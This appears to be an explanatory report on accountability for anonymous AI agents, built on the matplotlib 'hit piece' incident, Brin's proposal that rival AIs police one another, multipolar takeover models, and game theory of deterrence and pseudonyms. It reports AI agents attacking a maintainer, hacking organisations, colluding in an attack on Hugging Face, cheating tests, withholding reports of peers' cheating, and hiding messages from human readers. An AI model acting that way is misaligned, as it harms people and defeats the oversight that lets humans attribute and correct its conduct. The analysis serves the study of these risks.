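# Anonymous AI agent swarms and accountability in a world of many AIs

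## Agents, swarms and what it means to hold an actor to account

AI agents are software systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf with little supervision, such as browsing the web, writing code, sending messages and opening accounts. They are usually built around a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. If agents become numerous and hard to trace, the people they harm may be unable to find out who is responsible. That would also weaken the hope that, in a world with many powerful AIs, the AIs and their owners could keep one another in check, because they would need to know which rival did what.

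A case from February 2026 illustrates most of the difficulty of holding an agent to account. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library for the Python programming language. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recounted on his blog that an account named crabby-rathbun offered the project a small performance improvement on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. Shambaugh turned it down because the project wants its contributions to come from people, according to a press report logged in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. The account belonged to an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, which responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words that attacked Shambaugh by name and accused him of prejudice. The agent ran on OpenClaw, which Krebs on Security (2026) describes as an open-source agent designed to run on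 the user's own computer, so anyone could have started it.

Shambaugh told the story in a series of posts on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, and asked the agent's owner to get in touch. He used GitHub's activity data to establish that the agent had worked for 59 hours without a break and had published the attack eight hours in. He took this as good evidence that it was acting on its own, but he could not tell from the data whose agent it was. Some days later, someone wrote to him anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment. They said they had given it only very short instructions and had switched between models from several companies so that no single company saw everything it did. They did not explain why they left it running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without direction, 20% that the owner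 directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an agent.

### Agents, principals, vendors and swarms

In this report, an AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts over many steps, using tools such as browsers, accounts and code. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes this as a loop in which the model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out and feeds the result back, and the model plans again. A chatbot that only answers questions has no such loop. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which catalogues 30 prominent agents, applies a stricter test. To be included, an agent had to do most of a task without continuous input, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls of its own, change something in its environment, and cope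 with vague instructions across different tasks.

The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. In the Rathbun case, this is the anonymous experimenter. Principals do not always build their own agents. Staufer and colleagues point out that when a business sets up an agent on a platform such as HubSpot, the business and the platform provider both contribute to the agent, and neither can see everything the other put in.

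The model vendor is the company that runs the underlying model and holds the logs and customer accounts. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Owns This Agent?* that the vendor can see each request to the model, the reply, the time and the account, but not what the agent then does in the world. The victim can see the harm but not the account. Most agents in wide use have a vendor behind them. Nearly all of the 30 in the index rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. A principal can avoid having a vendor by downloading an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone is free to copy, and running it on their own machines. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) warned in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that people can use and modify such models beyond the original developer's control, and found that these models were less than a year behind the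 best closed ones.

A swarm is a set of many agents, often copies of one model, that work toward shared or linked goals. One principal may run the whole swarm, or the agents may answer to different principals.

### How many agents there are

Use of agents grew quickly in 2026. *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (OpenAI, 2026) put the weekly users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, at more than 5 million in early June. By the end of September, OpenAI was reporting more than 35 million for Codex and its workplace product ChatGPT Work together, and more than 1.2 billion for ChatGPT as a whole, according to *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The two agent figures cover different products, so a growth rate can't be calculated from them. The September figures suggest that people who use agents are still a small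 minority of people who use AI.

Companies' use of agents varies greatly with their size. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue reported scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. The survey had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, cautions that it records what respondents report about their employers rather than counting firms.

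These figures all count users and companies, but one user may run many agents. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues analysed Codex usage data in *The Shift to Agentic AI* and found that more than 10% of users manage three or more agents at the same time at some point each week. In *BOSSAI*, the security firm Acronis described an operator who used 12 agents to target organisations in 11 countries.

### Many powers or one

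Power can be concentrated even when there are many agents. In a multipolar future, many AIs or AI-backed actors hold power and none dominates. In the opposite case, one AI, or one company or government backed by AI, gains a lead that nobody else can contest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a dominant actor a "singleton". Today's agents are compatible with either outcome. Millions of people and firms deploy them, but a handful of companies supply most of the models, and a vendor that can cut off an agent's model has power over the agent that its owner may not have expected.

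If a single actor dominates, no one else can punish it, so the outcome depends on its aims and restraint. If several actors of comparable strength remain, they could punish one another for bad conduct. The science-fiction writer David Brin has argued that AIs could hold one another to account without an overseer, through reciprocal accountability, in which rivals watch, expose and sanction one another.

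Something like this already exists on a small scale. Reid and colleagues sort deployments of agents by how much governance the agents share. A single organisation may govern every agent in a system, or several organisations may agree on rules for a shared system. In what they call open environments, agents operate over public infrastructure with no central authority, and any governance comes from many separate parties. MJ Rathbun operated in this kind of environment.

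### The four steps of accountability

An actor is accountable when others can identify it, make it answer for an act and make it bear a cost. That takes four steps:

1. Someone notices the act.
2. Someone attributes it, by establishing which agent acted and which principal stands behind that agent.
3. The actor has to answer for it, whether to a court, a regulator, a business partner or the public.
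4. A sanction reaches something the actor cares about, such as money, reputation, liberty or access to a service.

All four worked in one episode of the Rathbun affair. When the news site Ars Technica covered the story, its senior AI reporter used an AI tool that fabricated quotations from Shambaugh. The fabrication came to light, and there was no doubt about who had published it. Ars Technica issued a statement admitting the error, and the reporter apologised. More than 1,300 reader comments then put pressure on the site's credibility, which is what a news organisation most needs. Shambaugh, though he was the injured party, cited this as an example of the system working as it should.

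For the agent's own post, the process stalled at attribution. Shambaugh noticed the attack at once and could tell that an AI had written it, but he could not trace the agent to a person. The owner's later message gave a partial explanation, but the owner chose when to give it and which questions to leave out, and nobody could verify it. Shambaugh asked the owner to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive. The owner lost one agent, which they could replace with a copy under another name.

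Each step can fail separately. Noticing is far from assured, though it is the easiest step to take for granted. Chocron and colleagues describe a romance-scam agent that talks to hundreds of people, each of whom sees only the persona they are talking to. Attribution can fail within a group of agents as well as between an agent and its owner. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passes a task to another agent, which then calls an outside service and receives sensitive data. The log records the call but not the delegation, so an investigator can identify the agent that made the call but not the one that started the task.

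Attribution is possible. Chocron and colleagues, who study the difficulty of tracing agents, hold that agents are not inherently more anonymous than humans and that existing methods are good enough for a single incident. Investigators can combine platform records, payment trails and court orders to find a name. The researchers worry about volume, because each case needs its own investigation across several organisations, and agents can generate cases faster than investigators can close them.

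Better tracing can identify the company behind an agent, but it does not guarantee that anyone will be held to account. Anthropic has disclosed that its models hacked into three other organisations during testing, so the company behind those agents is publicly known. Yet in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, an Associated Press report from September, Tucker (2026) writes that some legal experts believe criminal investigations of such attacks would face an extremely high burden, because the attacks were autonomous and there was no evidence that the companies had designed the models to break into other networks.

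Sanctions are also difficult because it is not always obvious what the actor is. A fine works on a company because the company wants to keep its money, but closing an agent's account works only if the account is worth something to the agent or the person behind it.

### Four conditions that pass for anonymity

An anonymous agent is one that others cannot link to a principal or to its own past conduct. In ordinary usage, "anonymous" covers at least four conditions, which cause different kinds of harm.

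People sometimes mistake an AI agent for a human. Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 agents in their index had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI, and that six explicitly use browser signatures and network addresses that make their traffic look like a person's. Missing documentation does not prove concealment, but the traffic settings are harder to excuse. Amazon threatened legal action against the AI company Perplexity because its browsing agent, Comet, did not identify itself as an agent. 55KRC's *AI Agents Use Fake Identities In Security Test, Target Real People* (2026) reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI used fake identities to target real people in British security tests. A victim who believes the agent is human will look for the wrong kind of culprit and probably underestimate how many other victims there are. Humans also pose as bots.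 Shambaugh cites an early estimate from Tsinghua University that such people produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A person who wants to escape blame for a post might well prefer that readers think a machine wrote it.

In other cases, people know that the actor is an AI agent but not whose it is. Shambaugh was in this position. The agent's profile had the crustacean emoji popular among OpenClaw users, and people soon recognized it as an AI. A rule requiring AIs to disclose that they are AIs would not have helped him. Even strong technical identification can fail to reveal the principal. ChatGPT Agent is the only one of the 30 agents in the index that attaches a cryptographic signature to each web request. A website can use the signature to confirm that the request came from ChatGPT Agent, but not to identify the customer using it.

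A pseudonym with a track record is a milder form of anonymity. The name crabby-rathbun corresponded to no legal person, but it stayed the same, so Shambaugh could reconstruct 59 hours of its activity and other maintainers could check its history before deciding whether to accept its code. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the account so that the record would survive. Courts can do little with a pseudonym, but it can acquire a reputation, which may be enough for many everyday dealings. How much that reputation restrains the holder depends on how much they would lose by abandoning the name. A trader with years of good reviews would lose more than someone who opened an account last week.

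Actors are hardest to hold to account when nothing links one act to the next. Chocron and colleagues mention a sockpuppet agent, which maintains many accounts that appear to be independent. Even noticing the wrongdoing is harder in this case, because a hundred small wrongs by one actor look like a hundred unrelated annoyances, none worth investigating. No reputation can form, good or bad, and blocking one account leaves the rest untouched.

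Whether each of the four conditions holds depends on the observer. An agent's victims may have no way to link its accounts to one another, while the company that runs its model may be able to trace them all to one customer in its logs. Rathbun's owner made this tracing harder by spreading the work over several vendors, and an owner who runs an open-weight model at home leaves no vendor with logs to check.

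## The argument that many rival AIs can keep one another in check

Brin made his case in *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, an essay WIRED published in 2023, when many people in the field were calling for a pause in AI development. He expected a pause to fail because the worst developers would ignore it. K. Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, had suggested in the 1980s that AIs could police AIs, and an essay on the website of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds research on emerging technologies, credits the idea to the roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children*. Brin added that AIs can hold one another to account only if each is a separate individual that the others can identify.

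### From rival elites to rival AIs

Brin argues from history that making the powerful compete under rules that limit cheating is the only method that has ever restrained people who prey on others, from thieves to kings. For example, lawyers oppose lawyers in court, companies compete in markets, and scientists look for mistakes in one another's work. He admits that the method has never worked perfectly and that cheaters keep trying to corrupt it. But courts and markets also rely on a judge or a state that both sides have to obey, which rivalry alone does not supply. The historical record is therefore weaker evidence for a system with no overseer than Brin suggests.

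He next argues that humans will soon be unable to follow what AIs are doing, so only other AIs will be quick enough to catch one that cheats or lies. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, compares this to the police needing cars to catch criminals in cars. Attackers can use AI to find security flaws, so software developers already rely on AI to find and patch them fast enough. She thinks auditors may need similar help as fraud becomes subtler, faster and more frequent.

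Brin concludes that people should set AIs to expose one another. An AI that caught another misbehaving would earn a reward, such as more memory, more processing power or access to physical resources. He argues that, unlike ordinary regulation, this system wouldn't require anyone to define every offence in advance, and that it could keep working after AIs became too advanced for human regulators, because the AIs keeping watch would improve too. He declines to say how a trial would work. This is a serious gap, since rewarding accusations also encourages false ones unless someone can check them. In his 2026 book, *AIlien Minds*, he partly fills the gap by proposing "disputation arenas", formal contests modelled on courtrooms and scientific peer review.

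This argument requires the AIs to be distinct individuals of roughly equal strength. Each would need a stable name and a home in the real world, which Brin would anchor in a particular piece of hardware. In a reply to a reader below his blog post *Claude answers GPT re ailien minds* (2026), he wrote that incentives for accountability work only on entities that have individuality. If nobody can tell where one AI stops and the next begins, there is no particular AI to reward or punish.

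Brin ends the WIRED essay by saying that he does not know whether the scheme will work, but that nothing else can.

### The castle, the blob and Skynet

According to Brin, people usually picture AI in one of three forms, none of which allows this kind of accountability. In one, a few large institutions such as Google, OpenAI or the Chinese state each run their own AI. He compares them to feudal lords in castles, and worries that they will use their AIs to avoid answering for what they do. In another, all AI merges into a single despotic entity, like Skynet in the *Terminator* films, leaving no rivals to check it.

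Brin calls the remaining form the blob, after a 1958 horror film. In this form, AI has no fixed boundaries and divides, copies itself and spreads through every gap in the digital world, causing chaos. Suppose one copy commits a fraud. Deleting it leaves the others unharmed, and they can make another. Deleting every copy, if anyone could find them all, would destroy many that took no part. By the time a victim complains, the program may have split into versions that differ from the one that committed the fraud. Brin points out that copying would also be a problem for democracy, because a being that could copy itself without limit could also multiply its votes.

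Today's agents have features of both the castle and the blob, since a few vendors run most of the models but anyone can start, copy or abandon an agent. In an interview for Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026), Brin called current models "amorphous" and warned that they lacked the individuation that accountability needs. His updates to *AIlien Minds* (2026) cite the MJ Rathbun affair as an example of real misconduct by an AI agent, and include a quotation describing the agent as "of unknown ownership". In the same post he argues against controlling AIs tightly, because that would create incentives to escape, and the ones that escaped would be the ancestors of later AIs. A reader replied that humans each run on their own hardware but an AI may not, and that Brin's solutions may not apply to an AI that is not an individual. This is a good objection, because Brin's scheme depends on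 AIs becoming individuals, and most of them currently are not.

### Why many AIs might be safer than one

Others have argued for having many AIs without relying on Brin's reading of history. In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new superintelligent AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning its values match humanity's. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome, whereas if many survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side. They think having many survive is better, because a minority of powerful allies may be enough to keep humans alive. Humans might also join coalitions with AIs that do not share their values, much as small states gain influence through alliances.

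Under the same assumption, the chance that at least one of ten independent AIs is aligned rises to about 65%, but at least one is almost certainly misaligned. Having many AIs is therefore safer only if the others can contain the misaligned ones. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) conjectures that if even one of several highly capable AIs stands to gain from seizing power, some conflict is unavoidable. The technologist Ramez Naam, who favours spreading AI widely, writes in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026) that he would reconsider if he believed a single model could pose a material risk of extinction on its own.

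The thought experiment also assumes that each AI's values are independent of the others'. A thousand copies of one model would probably share its values, so for this purpose they are closer to one AI than to a thousand. Since nearly all prominent agents run on models from three companies, the number of agents in use greatly overstates how many independent chances humanity has.

Many supporters of a multipolar future worry more about the people who control AI than about AI itself. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, warn that a few people with exclusive access to powerful systems could use them to seize control of a state. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power in the United States. As a precaution, *How to Make the Future Better*, from the research group Forethought,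 suggests buying military AI from several providers and having several branches of government oversee it. The rivals in this version of the argument are institutions that can be identified and located, so it depends on much weaker assumptions than Brin's.

The book *Gaming the Future*, by Allison Duettmann, Mark S. Miller and Christine Peterson, uses the US Constitution as its model. Its chapter on AI, *Welcome New Players*, notes that the founders gave each official limited powers and set institutions against one another, rather than trying to design a government with perfect aims. They accepted slower government in return for a lower risk of tyranny. The chapter also argues that pursuing a single dominant AI is dangerous even before anyone succeeds. A nuclear-armed state that believes a rival is about to gain permanent control of the world has a reason to attack first, even if the dominant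 AI is impossible to build.

### How much force a group can muster

The blogger quevivasbien, in *"Redundant" AI alignment*, built a simple model of how well a group of AIs could restrain one that had gone out of control. Each AI has a capability, x. If M equal AIs worked together perfectly, they would have a joint capability of M times x. Since working together has costs, the model multiplies that total by M^(−c), where c is the cost of collaboration, which leaves:

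joint capability = M^(1−c) × x

The group can shut down the errant AI if the group's joint capability is higher than the errant AI's. With 100 AIs and no cost of collaboration (c = 0), the joint capability is 100x. With c = 0.5, it is only 10x. Rearranging the formula gives the number of AIs needed to restrain one that is ten times as capable as each of them.

| Cost of collaboration (c) | Joint capability of 100 AIs | AIs needed against one ten times as capable |
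|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100x | More than 10 |
| 0.5 | 10x | More than 100 |
| 0.8 | About 2.5x | More than 100,000 |
| 1 | x | No number is enough |

When c is 1 or more, the AIs gain nothing by cooperating, and the outcome depends on the most capable AI. In this case, if more capable AIs are also more likely to go wrong, adding AIs makes the outcome worse, because it raises the expected capability of the most capable one.

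The model also accounts for the possibility that escaping is easier than catching. It multiplies the joint capability by a factor that is below 1 when the errant AI has the advantage. The author's middle guess for this factor is about 0.37, which would cut the 10x in the example to 3.7x.

The author then ran simulations in which each AI had, on average, a 5% chance of going out of control. While the AIs' capabilities were still fairly similar, having ten AIs kept the risk of catastrophe to 15% or less, with 95% confidence, and having 200 kept it to 1% or less. After capabilities had spread far apart, a risk above 10% remained quite likely even with 200 AIs. The author acknowledges that these percentages depend on guesses about every input. The finding that risk rises as capabilities spread apart is more believable, because a few exceptionally strong AIs can outmatch many weak ones.

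The model leaves out the search for the culprit. It allows for an AI that hides its intentions until the best moment to strike, but once that AI acts, the others know which one to move against. If they could identify the errant AI only half the time, then in the other half a joint capability of 100x would help them no more than 10x, because they wouldn't know which AI to use it against.

### AIs may side with one another

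The checks in a constitution work partly because officials find it hard to conspire in secret, but AIs may find it easier. *Welcome New Players* describes an experiment in which De Witt and colleagues gave an AI damaging inside information about Microsoft and told it not to reveal this, but allowed it to talk about the weather. When someone asked about investing in Microsoft, the AI mentioned clouds on the horizon. This meant little to human readers, but a second AI recognised it as a warning about the company. AIs that can read one another's code may also be able to make promises that humans cannot match, and so cooperate better with each other than with people. Cotra considers an extreme case in which the AIs running the American and Chinese militaries join forces against both governments despite having different goals.

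In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that over 90% of the 533 agents then active on a shared message board joined in. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they took part because they thought it would help the group and were inclined to help their "peers". These agents came from one company and had a common interest in cheating the same test, so their behaviour is only weak evidence of how real rivals would act.

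The usual reply is that a conspiracy needs everyone to keep quiet, so one honest member can break it. In January 2026, Brin called on his blog for types of AI varied enough to check on one another. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026), a position paper, argues that whistleblowing by artificial agents needs protection and perhaps should be compulsory. This works only if some AIs report what they see.

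Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) tested that in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* They gave teams of three agents coding tasks that nobody could complete honestly, because one of the automated tests contradicted the instructions. In 140 of the teams, a scripted fourth member called Agent 4 announced in the team chat that it had cheated to pass. About 30% of the 420 agents in those teams mentioned the cheating in their final reports to the user. Nearly all the variation came from the choice of model. Two Claude models reported the cheating in 87% to 97% of cases, and the five models from other companies did so in 0% to 20%. One of those five, GPT-5.6 Sol, never opened the message, so it had nothing to report. Telling the agents that a human auditor was reading the chat made no reliable difference.

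The result gives Brin some support, since some AIs do report wrongdoing without any reward, and a mixed population would probably contain a few of them. But the researchers made reporting easy, because the cheat confessed under a fixed name and the agents lost nothing by passing the confession on. The experiment also did not test the rewards that Brin would add.

### Competition may reward carelessness

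Rivals can do harm by racing even if they don't collude. A company that spends months on safety testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country that fears falling behind may accept risks it would otherwise refuse. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein see persistent conflict as the main danger of a world with many AIs, because humans could become civilian casualties of a long war between the AIs. They describe their preference for many AIs as tentative, and accept that gambling on a single AI could be safer if such conflict were likely enough.

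Bad habits can also spread without a race. In the experiment by Ozer and colleagues, 62.9% of agents cheated when the fourth team member stayed silent and 66.2% did so when it admitted cheating. The effect was much larger for some models. Among agents running on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, cheating rose from 78.3% to 98.3%, and some of them explained that they were following the team's practice. Mixing vendors did not clearly solve the problem. In a smaller set of teams with agents from three companies, cheating was again higher after the admission, at 71.7% against 60.0%, but there were too few of these teams for a firm conclusion.

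Defenders of a multipolar future reply that the race is worst when the winner takes everything. *Welcome New Players* argues that if no single victory can bring permanent control, competitors have less reason to cut corners or strike first. This is plausible for states that fear conquest, but much less so for companies that fear only a loss of market share. Defenders also reply that good conduct spreads as well as bad. When the scripted team member said it had left the faulty test failing and explained why, cheating fell to 55.7% overall and to 45.0% among the DeepSeek agents, though the effect did not appear in the mixed-vendor teams. Competition can also favour careful developers if customers can recognise them, which depends on reputation and therefore on stable names.

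### One rival may pull too far ahead

Brin's scheme assumes that the AIs are of roughly equal strength. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how easily that could fail. In their model, the first very capable AI tries to disable its rivals permanently, and the second tries to prepare a defence. Let A be the time needed to plan and carry out the attack, D the time needed to prepare the defence, and L the lag between the first AI and the second. The leader wins outright if:

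A < L + D

The defender starts later than the attacker, so it has to make up this lag as well as prepare its defence. In one example, a person expects the lag to last months, while an attack or a defence takes days. The probability of a single winner is at least 92%. In another example, an attack takes 30 units of time on average, the lag is 15 and a defence takes 3, and the probability is about 0.3%. A larger number of serious competitors would tend to shorten the lag.

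Supporters reply that the leading AI developers are close together. Cotra wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all been within a few months of one another. Naam argues that AI has no natural monopoly because customers can switch models at almost no cost. But *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that a small early lead may compound into a much larger one, because more capable AIs help to build their successors.

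A lead of a few months could be decisive if the leader needed only days to disable every rival, but the others would have time to catch up if it needed years. Cotra considers the situation extremely precarious despite the close race, particularly if AI starts improving itself very quickly. The objection is strongest against a system in which AIs are the only restraint. Governments could also try to keep rivals comparable, for example by preventing any one company from supplying all of a country's military AI.

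### Which steps depend on identity

AIs can provide some protection without knowing who the attacker is. An AI that finds and fixes a security flaw protects the software against everyone who might have exploited the flaw. Brin's point about speed therefore holds for defence, even against anonymous agents.

Denunciation is harder when agents are anonymous. The agents that reported Agent 4 could tell the user which team member had cheated. If Agent 4 had used a new name for each message, their reports would have shown little more than that someone was cheating. If denunciation is rewarded, an owner who secretly controls two agents could also have one misbehave and the other denounce it, then collect the reward. In the joint-restraint model, the AIs need to know which of them is the culprit and how many of them there really are, since a group of 100 might include 40 copies controlled by the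 actor it is trying to restrain. Rough equality is just as hard to judge when an actor can look small by dividing its resources among agents that appear unrelated.

The kind of identity an AI agent needs depends on whom a penalty is meant to restrain. If the penalty is meant to restrain the owner, others only need to be able to link the agent's action to a human principal. We can call this link thin identity. Brin wants AIs themselves to respond to rewards and penalties, even after humans can no longer supervise them. That requires thick identity, a stable boundary around an AI with coherent goals, so that a penalty reaches the AI that did the harm. A blob could have thin identity if every copy carried its owner's registration number, but it would still lack thick identity.

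The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a small version of this problem. MINT's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that they began to use cryptographic signatures after one agent accidentally posted under another's name on the message board. Nineteen agents published the keys needed to verify their messages, and they sent 429 signed messages that day. At least one agent acted on a signature without checking it.

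## Why anonymity weakens deterrence and cooperation

A penalty restrains an agent's owner only if the owner expects it to arrive. For someone who weighs gains against expected losses, a sanction deters an act when:

chance of detection × chance of attribution × sanction > gain

The chance of attribution here is the share of noticed cases that investigators trace to an owner.

Suppose an owner could make $10,000 by having an agent defraud a company. The company has a 50% chance of noticing, investigators trace 80% of the frauds that companies notice, and the penalty is $50,000. The expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.8 × $50,000 = $20,000, which is twice the gain. If investigators trace only 5%, the expected penalty drops to $1,250 and the fraud pays. In this example, the penalty stops deterring fraud once investigators trace fewer than 40% of the cases that companies notice.

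A harsher penalty could in principle make up for poor attribution, but with an attribution rate of 5% it would have to exceed $400,000, which many owners could not pay. Better detection would not be enough either, because the expected penalty would be only $2,500 even if the company noticed every fraud.

The attribution rate can fall this far just because the number of incidents grows, even if no single agent becomes harder to trace. Chocron and colleagues worried about this problem. If investigators can trace 80 frauds a month, they trace 80% when there are 100 frauds that month and 5% when there are 1,600.

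Deterrence also depends heavily on whether investigators can connect one act to another. An owner who commits 100 of these frauds makes $1 million. With attribution at 5%, each fraud has a 2.5% chance of leading to a penalty, so the expected penalty for all 100 is $125,000. But there is about a 92% chance that at least one of them leads to a penalty. If that case led investigators to the other 99, the expected penalty would be about $4.6 million, far more than the owner makes. An owner can avoid that risk by using a new, unconnected account for each fraud.

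The inequality simplifies how people behave, since many misjudge small probabilities. It also assumes that the owner chose the act, which may not be true in the Rathbun case. A penalty for an act the owner did not plan can work only by making owners more careful in advance.

### How often partners have to recognise a cheat

Courts are not the only source of penalties. Customers, suppliers and allies can refuse to deal with someone who has cheated before, and rivals in a multipolar future would have to rely heavily on sanctions of this kind. Game theorists study them with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. A common version has these payoffs:

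- Both players get 3 if both cooperate (R, the reward).
- Both get 1 if both defect (P, the punishment).
- If only one defects, the defector gets 5 (T, the temptation) and the cooperator gets 0 (S, the sucker's payoff).

Defecting gives a player a higher payoff in a single round, whatever the other player does, but it may not over many rounds, because future partners can respond to how the player acted before.

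Suppose an agent meets a different partner each round, and every partner cooperates unless it recognises the agent as a past defector. Each partner recognises a past defector with probability q. The agent values a payoff in the next round at d times the same payoff now, where the discount factor d lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for more patient agents.

1. An agent that always cooperates gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − d) in total.
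2. An agent that always defects gets 5 in the first round. In each later round it gets 1 if its partner recognises it and 5 if not, for an average of 5 − 4q. The total is 5 + d(5 − 4q)/(1 − d).
3. Cooperating is at least as good when the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − d gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4dq, which rearranges to:

d × q ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 2/4 = 1/2

At d = 0.9, q must be at least about 0.56, so partners have to recognise a past defector more than half the time. Even an agent that values the future almost as much as the present, with d close to 1, does better by defecting if partners recognise it less than half the time.

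The threshold rises with the temptation to cheat. If T were 3.5 instead of 5, the right-hand side would fall to 0.2, and at d = 0.9 a recognition rate of 22% would be enough. Anonymity should therefore do the most damage to dealings where one party can gain a lot by cheating once.

Mistaking honest agents for defectors makes honesty less rewarding, so a system that often blames the wrong agent can undo some of the benefit of catching defectors. Suppose partners also mistake an honest agent for a past defector in one round out of ten, and the honest agent gets 0 in those rounds. The recognition rate needed to sustain cooperation at d = 0.9 then rises from 0.56 to 0.63.

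The agent has no control over q in this calculation, but on the internet it often has a lot, because it can abandon a name as soon as the name becomes a liability.

### What a new name costs

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a woman who told an online support group that she had an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend. When the members found out that she was lying, she moved to other groups, including one for survivors of sexual abuse, which also expelled her. In the last group she was known to have joined, she claimed to be dying of AIDS. Each group punished her as severely as it could, but she lost only a name, which she could easily replace.

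A penalty attached to a name cannot leave its holder worse off than starting over under a new name would. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022), a survey of the game theory, expresses this as a limit on how badly a community can treat an established member, who can always come back as a newcomer. If names are free and newcomers are treated like everyone else, the penalty has no effect. For penalties to work, the community therefore has to distrust newcomers or charge them.

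Friedman and Resnick calculated how much cooperation is lost when people can change names freely. In their model, members of a large population meet in random pairs each round to play a prisoner's dilemma, and everyone can look up the full history of any name. Each round, a fraction α of the players leaves and the same number of newcomers arrives. When names are permanent, nearly everyone cooperates if players defect against anyone who broke the rules in the previous round. When players can change names, a defector can return under a new name as an apparent newcomer.

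The remedy is for newcomers to "pay their dues". They have to cooperate with established players, who some of the time defect against them. An established player who cheats then has to start again and pay dues a second time, which is enough to deter cheating. But honest newcomers pay too. As a share of what full cooperation would yield, the average payoff is about:

1 − α/(2 − α)

This comes to 99.5% if 1% of players leave each round, about 95% if 10% leave, and about 89% if 20% leave. Friedman and Resnick proved that when players occasionally make mistakes, no other arrangement in a large population can do noticeably better.

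Cooperation is fragile if everyone trusts newcomers but stops cooperating as soon as anyone misbehaves. This threat would keep perfect players honest, but in practice one mistyped key could end cooperation for the whole population. Friedman and Resnick also find it hard to imagine that nobody would bring such a system down for fun.

Real communities do put newcomers at a disadvantage. Sellers on eBay waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before shipping the goods, but shipped to established buyers at once. When people traded cards for the game Magic, the trader without a reputation had to send a card first. Distrust can also do harm that is harder to measure. In an online group of about 400 parents of premature babies, a girl who said she was 15 deceived the members for months. Afterwards a coordinator began to check that members were real parents, some people stopped posting, and the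 suspicion put off some newcomers.

A loss of 5% or 10% seems tolerable, and it shows that free pseudonyms need not destroy cooperation. But the proof covers only cases where α is below 0.3, meaning that players stay for more than three rounds on average. Many AI agents exist for a single task. An agent that will never play again has no standing to protect, so its owner would have to bear the dues, which requires linking the agent to the owner. Friedman and Resnick also assume that each name's history is accurate, but one actor posing as many could fill it with false praise.

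Charging a fee for each name avoids the mistreatment of newcomers but can shut out poor players. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which rich players feel the loss of money only a hundredth as much as poor ones, and players stay for ten rounds on average. Cheating once gains a player one unit, so the fee must exceed 100 units to deter a rich player from cheating and then buying a new name. A poor player, who can expect to earn only about 10 units in total, would stay out. For agents, a fee high enough to restrain a well-funded company could exclude a hobbyist or a small charity.

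Their preferred solution is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. A trusted intermediary gives each person a single pseudonym for each area of activity, such as health support groups, and never issues a second. A cryptographic method called a blind signature lets the intermediary certify the pseudonym without seeing it, much as someone can sign a letter through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. Other players cooperate with holders of these identifiers and distrust everyone else. In the model, this restores nearly full cooperation without anyone revealing a legal name. Others can punish a cheat by refusing to deal with it as long as they can link its acts to one another, even if they don't know who it is.

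The scheme works only if the intermediary can tell whether the same person has asked for an identifier before. This is difficult but possible with people, whereas with agents the intermediary would first have to decide what counts as one applicant, since an owner can start a thousand copies in an afternoon. If it issued one identifier per owner, all of an owner's agents would share a reputation, and the intermediary would again need to know who the owners are.

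### Cooperation among strangers

In theory, strangers who cannot recognise each other can still sustain cooperation if one defection sets off a punishment that spreads. Kandori (1992) showed this in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, as did Ellison (1994) in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*.

Every player starts by cooperating and switches to defection after meeting a single defector. A player who cheats turns their partner into a defector, and in the next round the two of them turn two more. Eventually the whole population defects, and the cheat, though still anonymous, suffers along with everyone else. If the players are patient enough, this prospect keeps them all cooperating.

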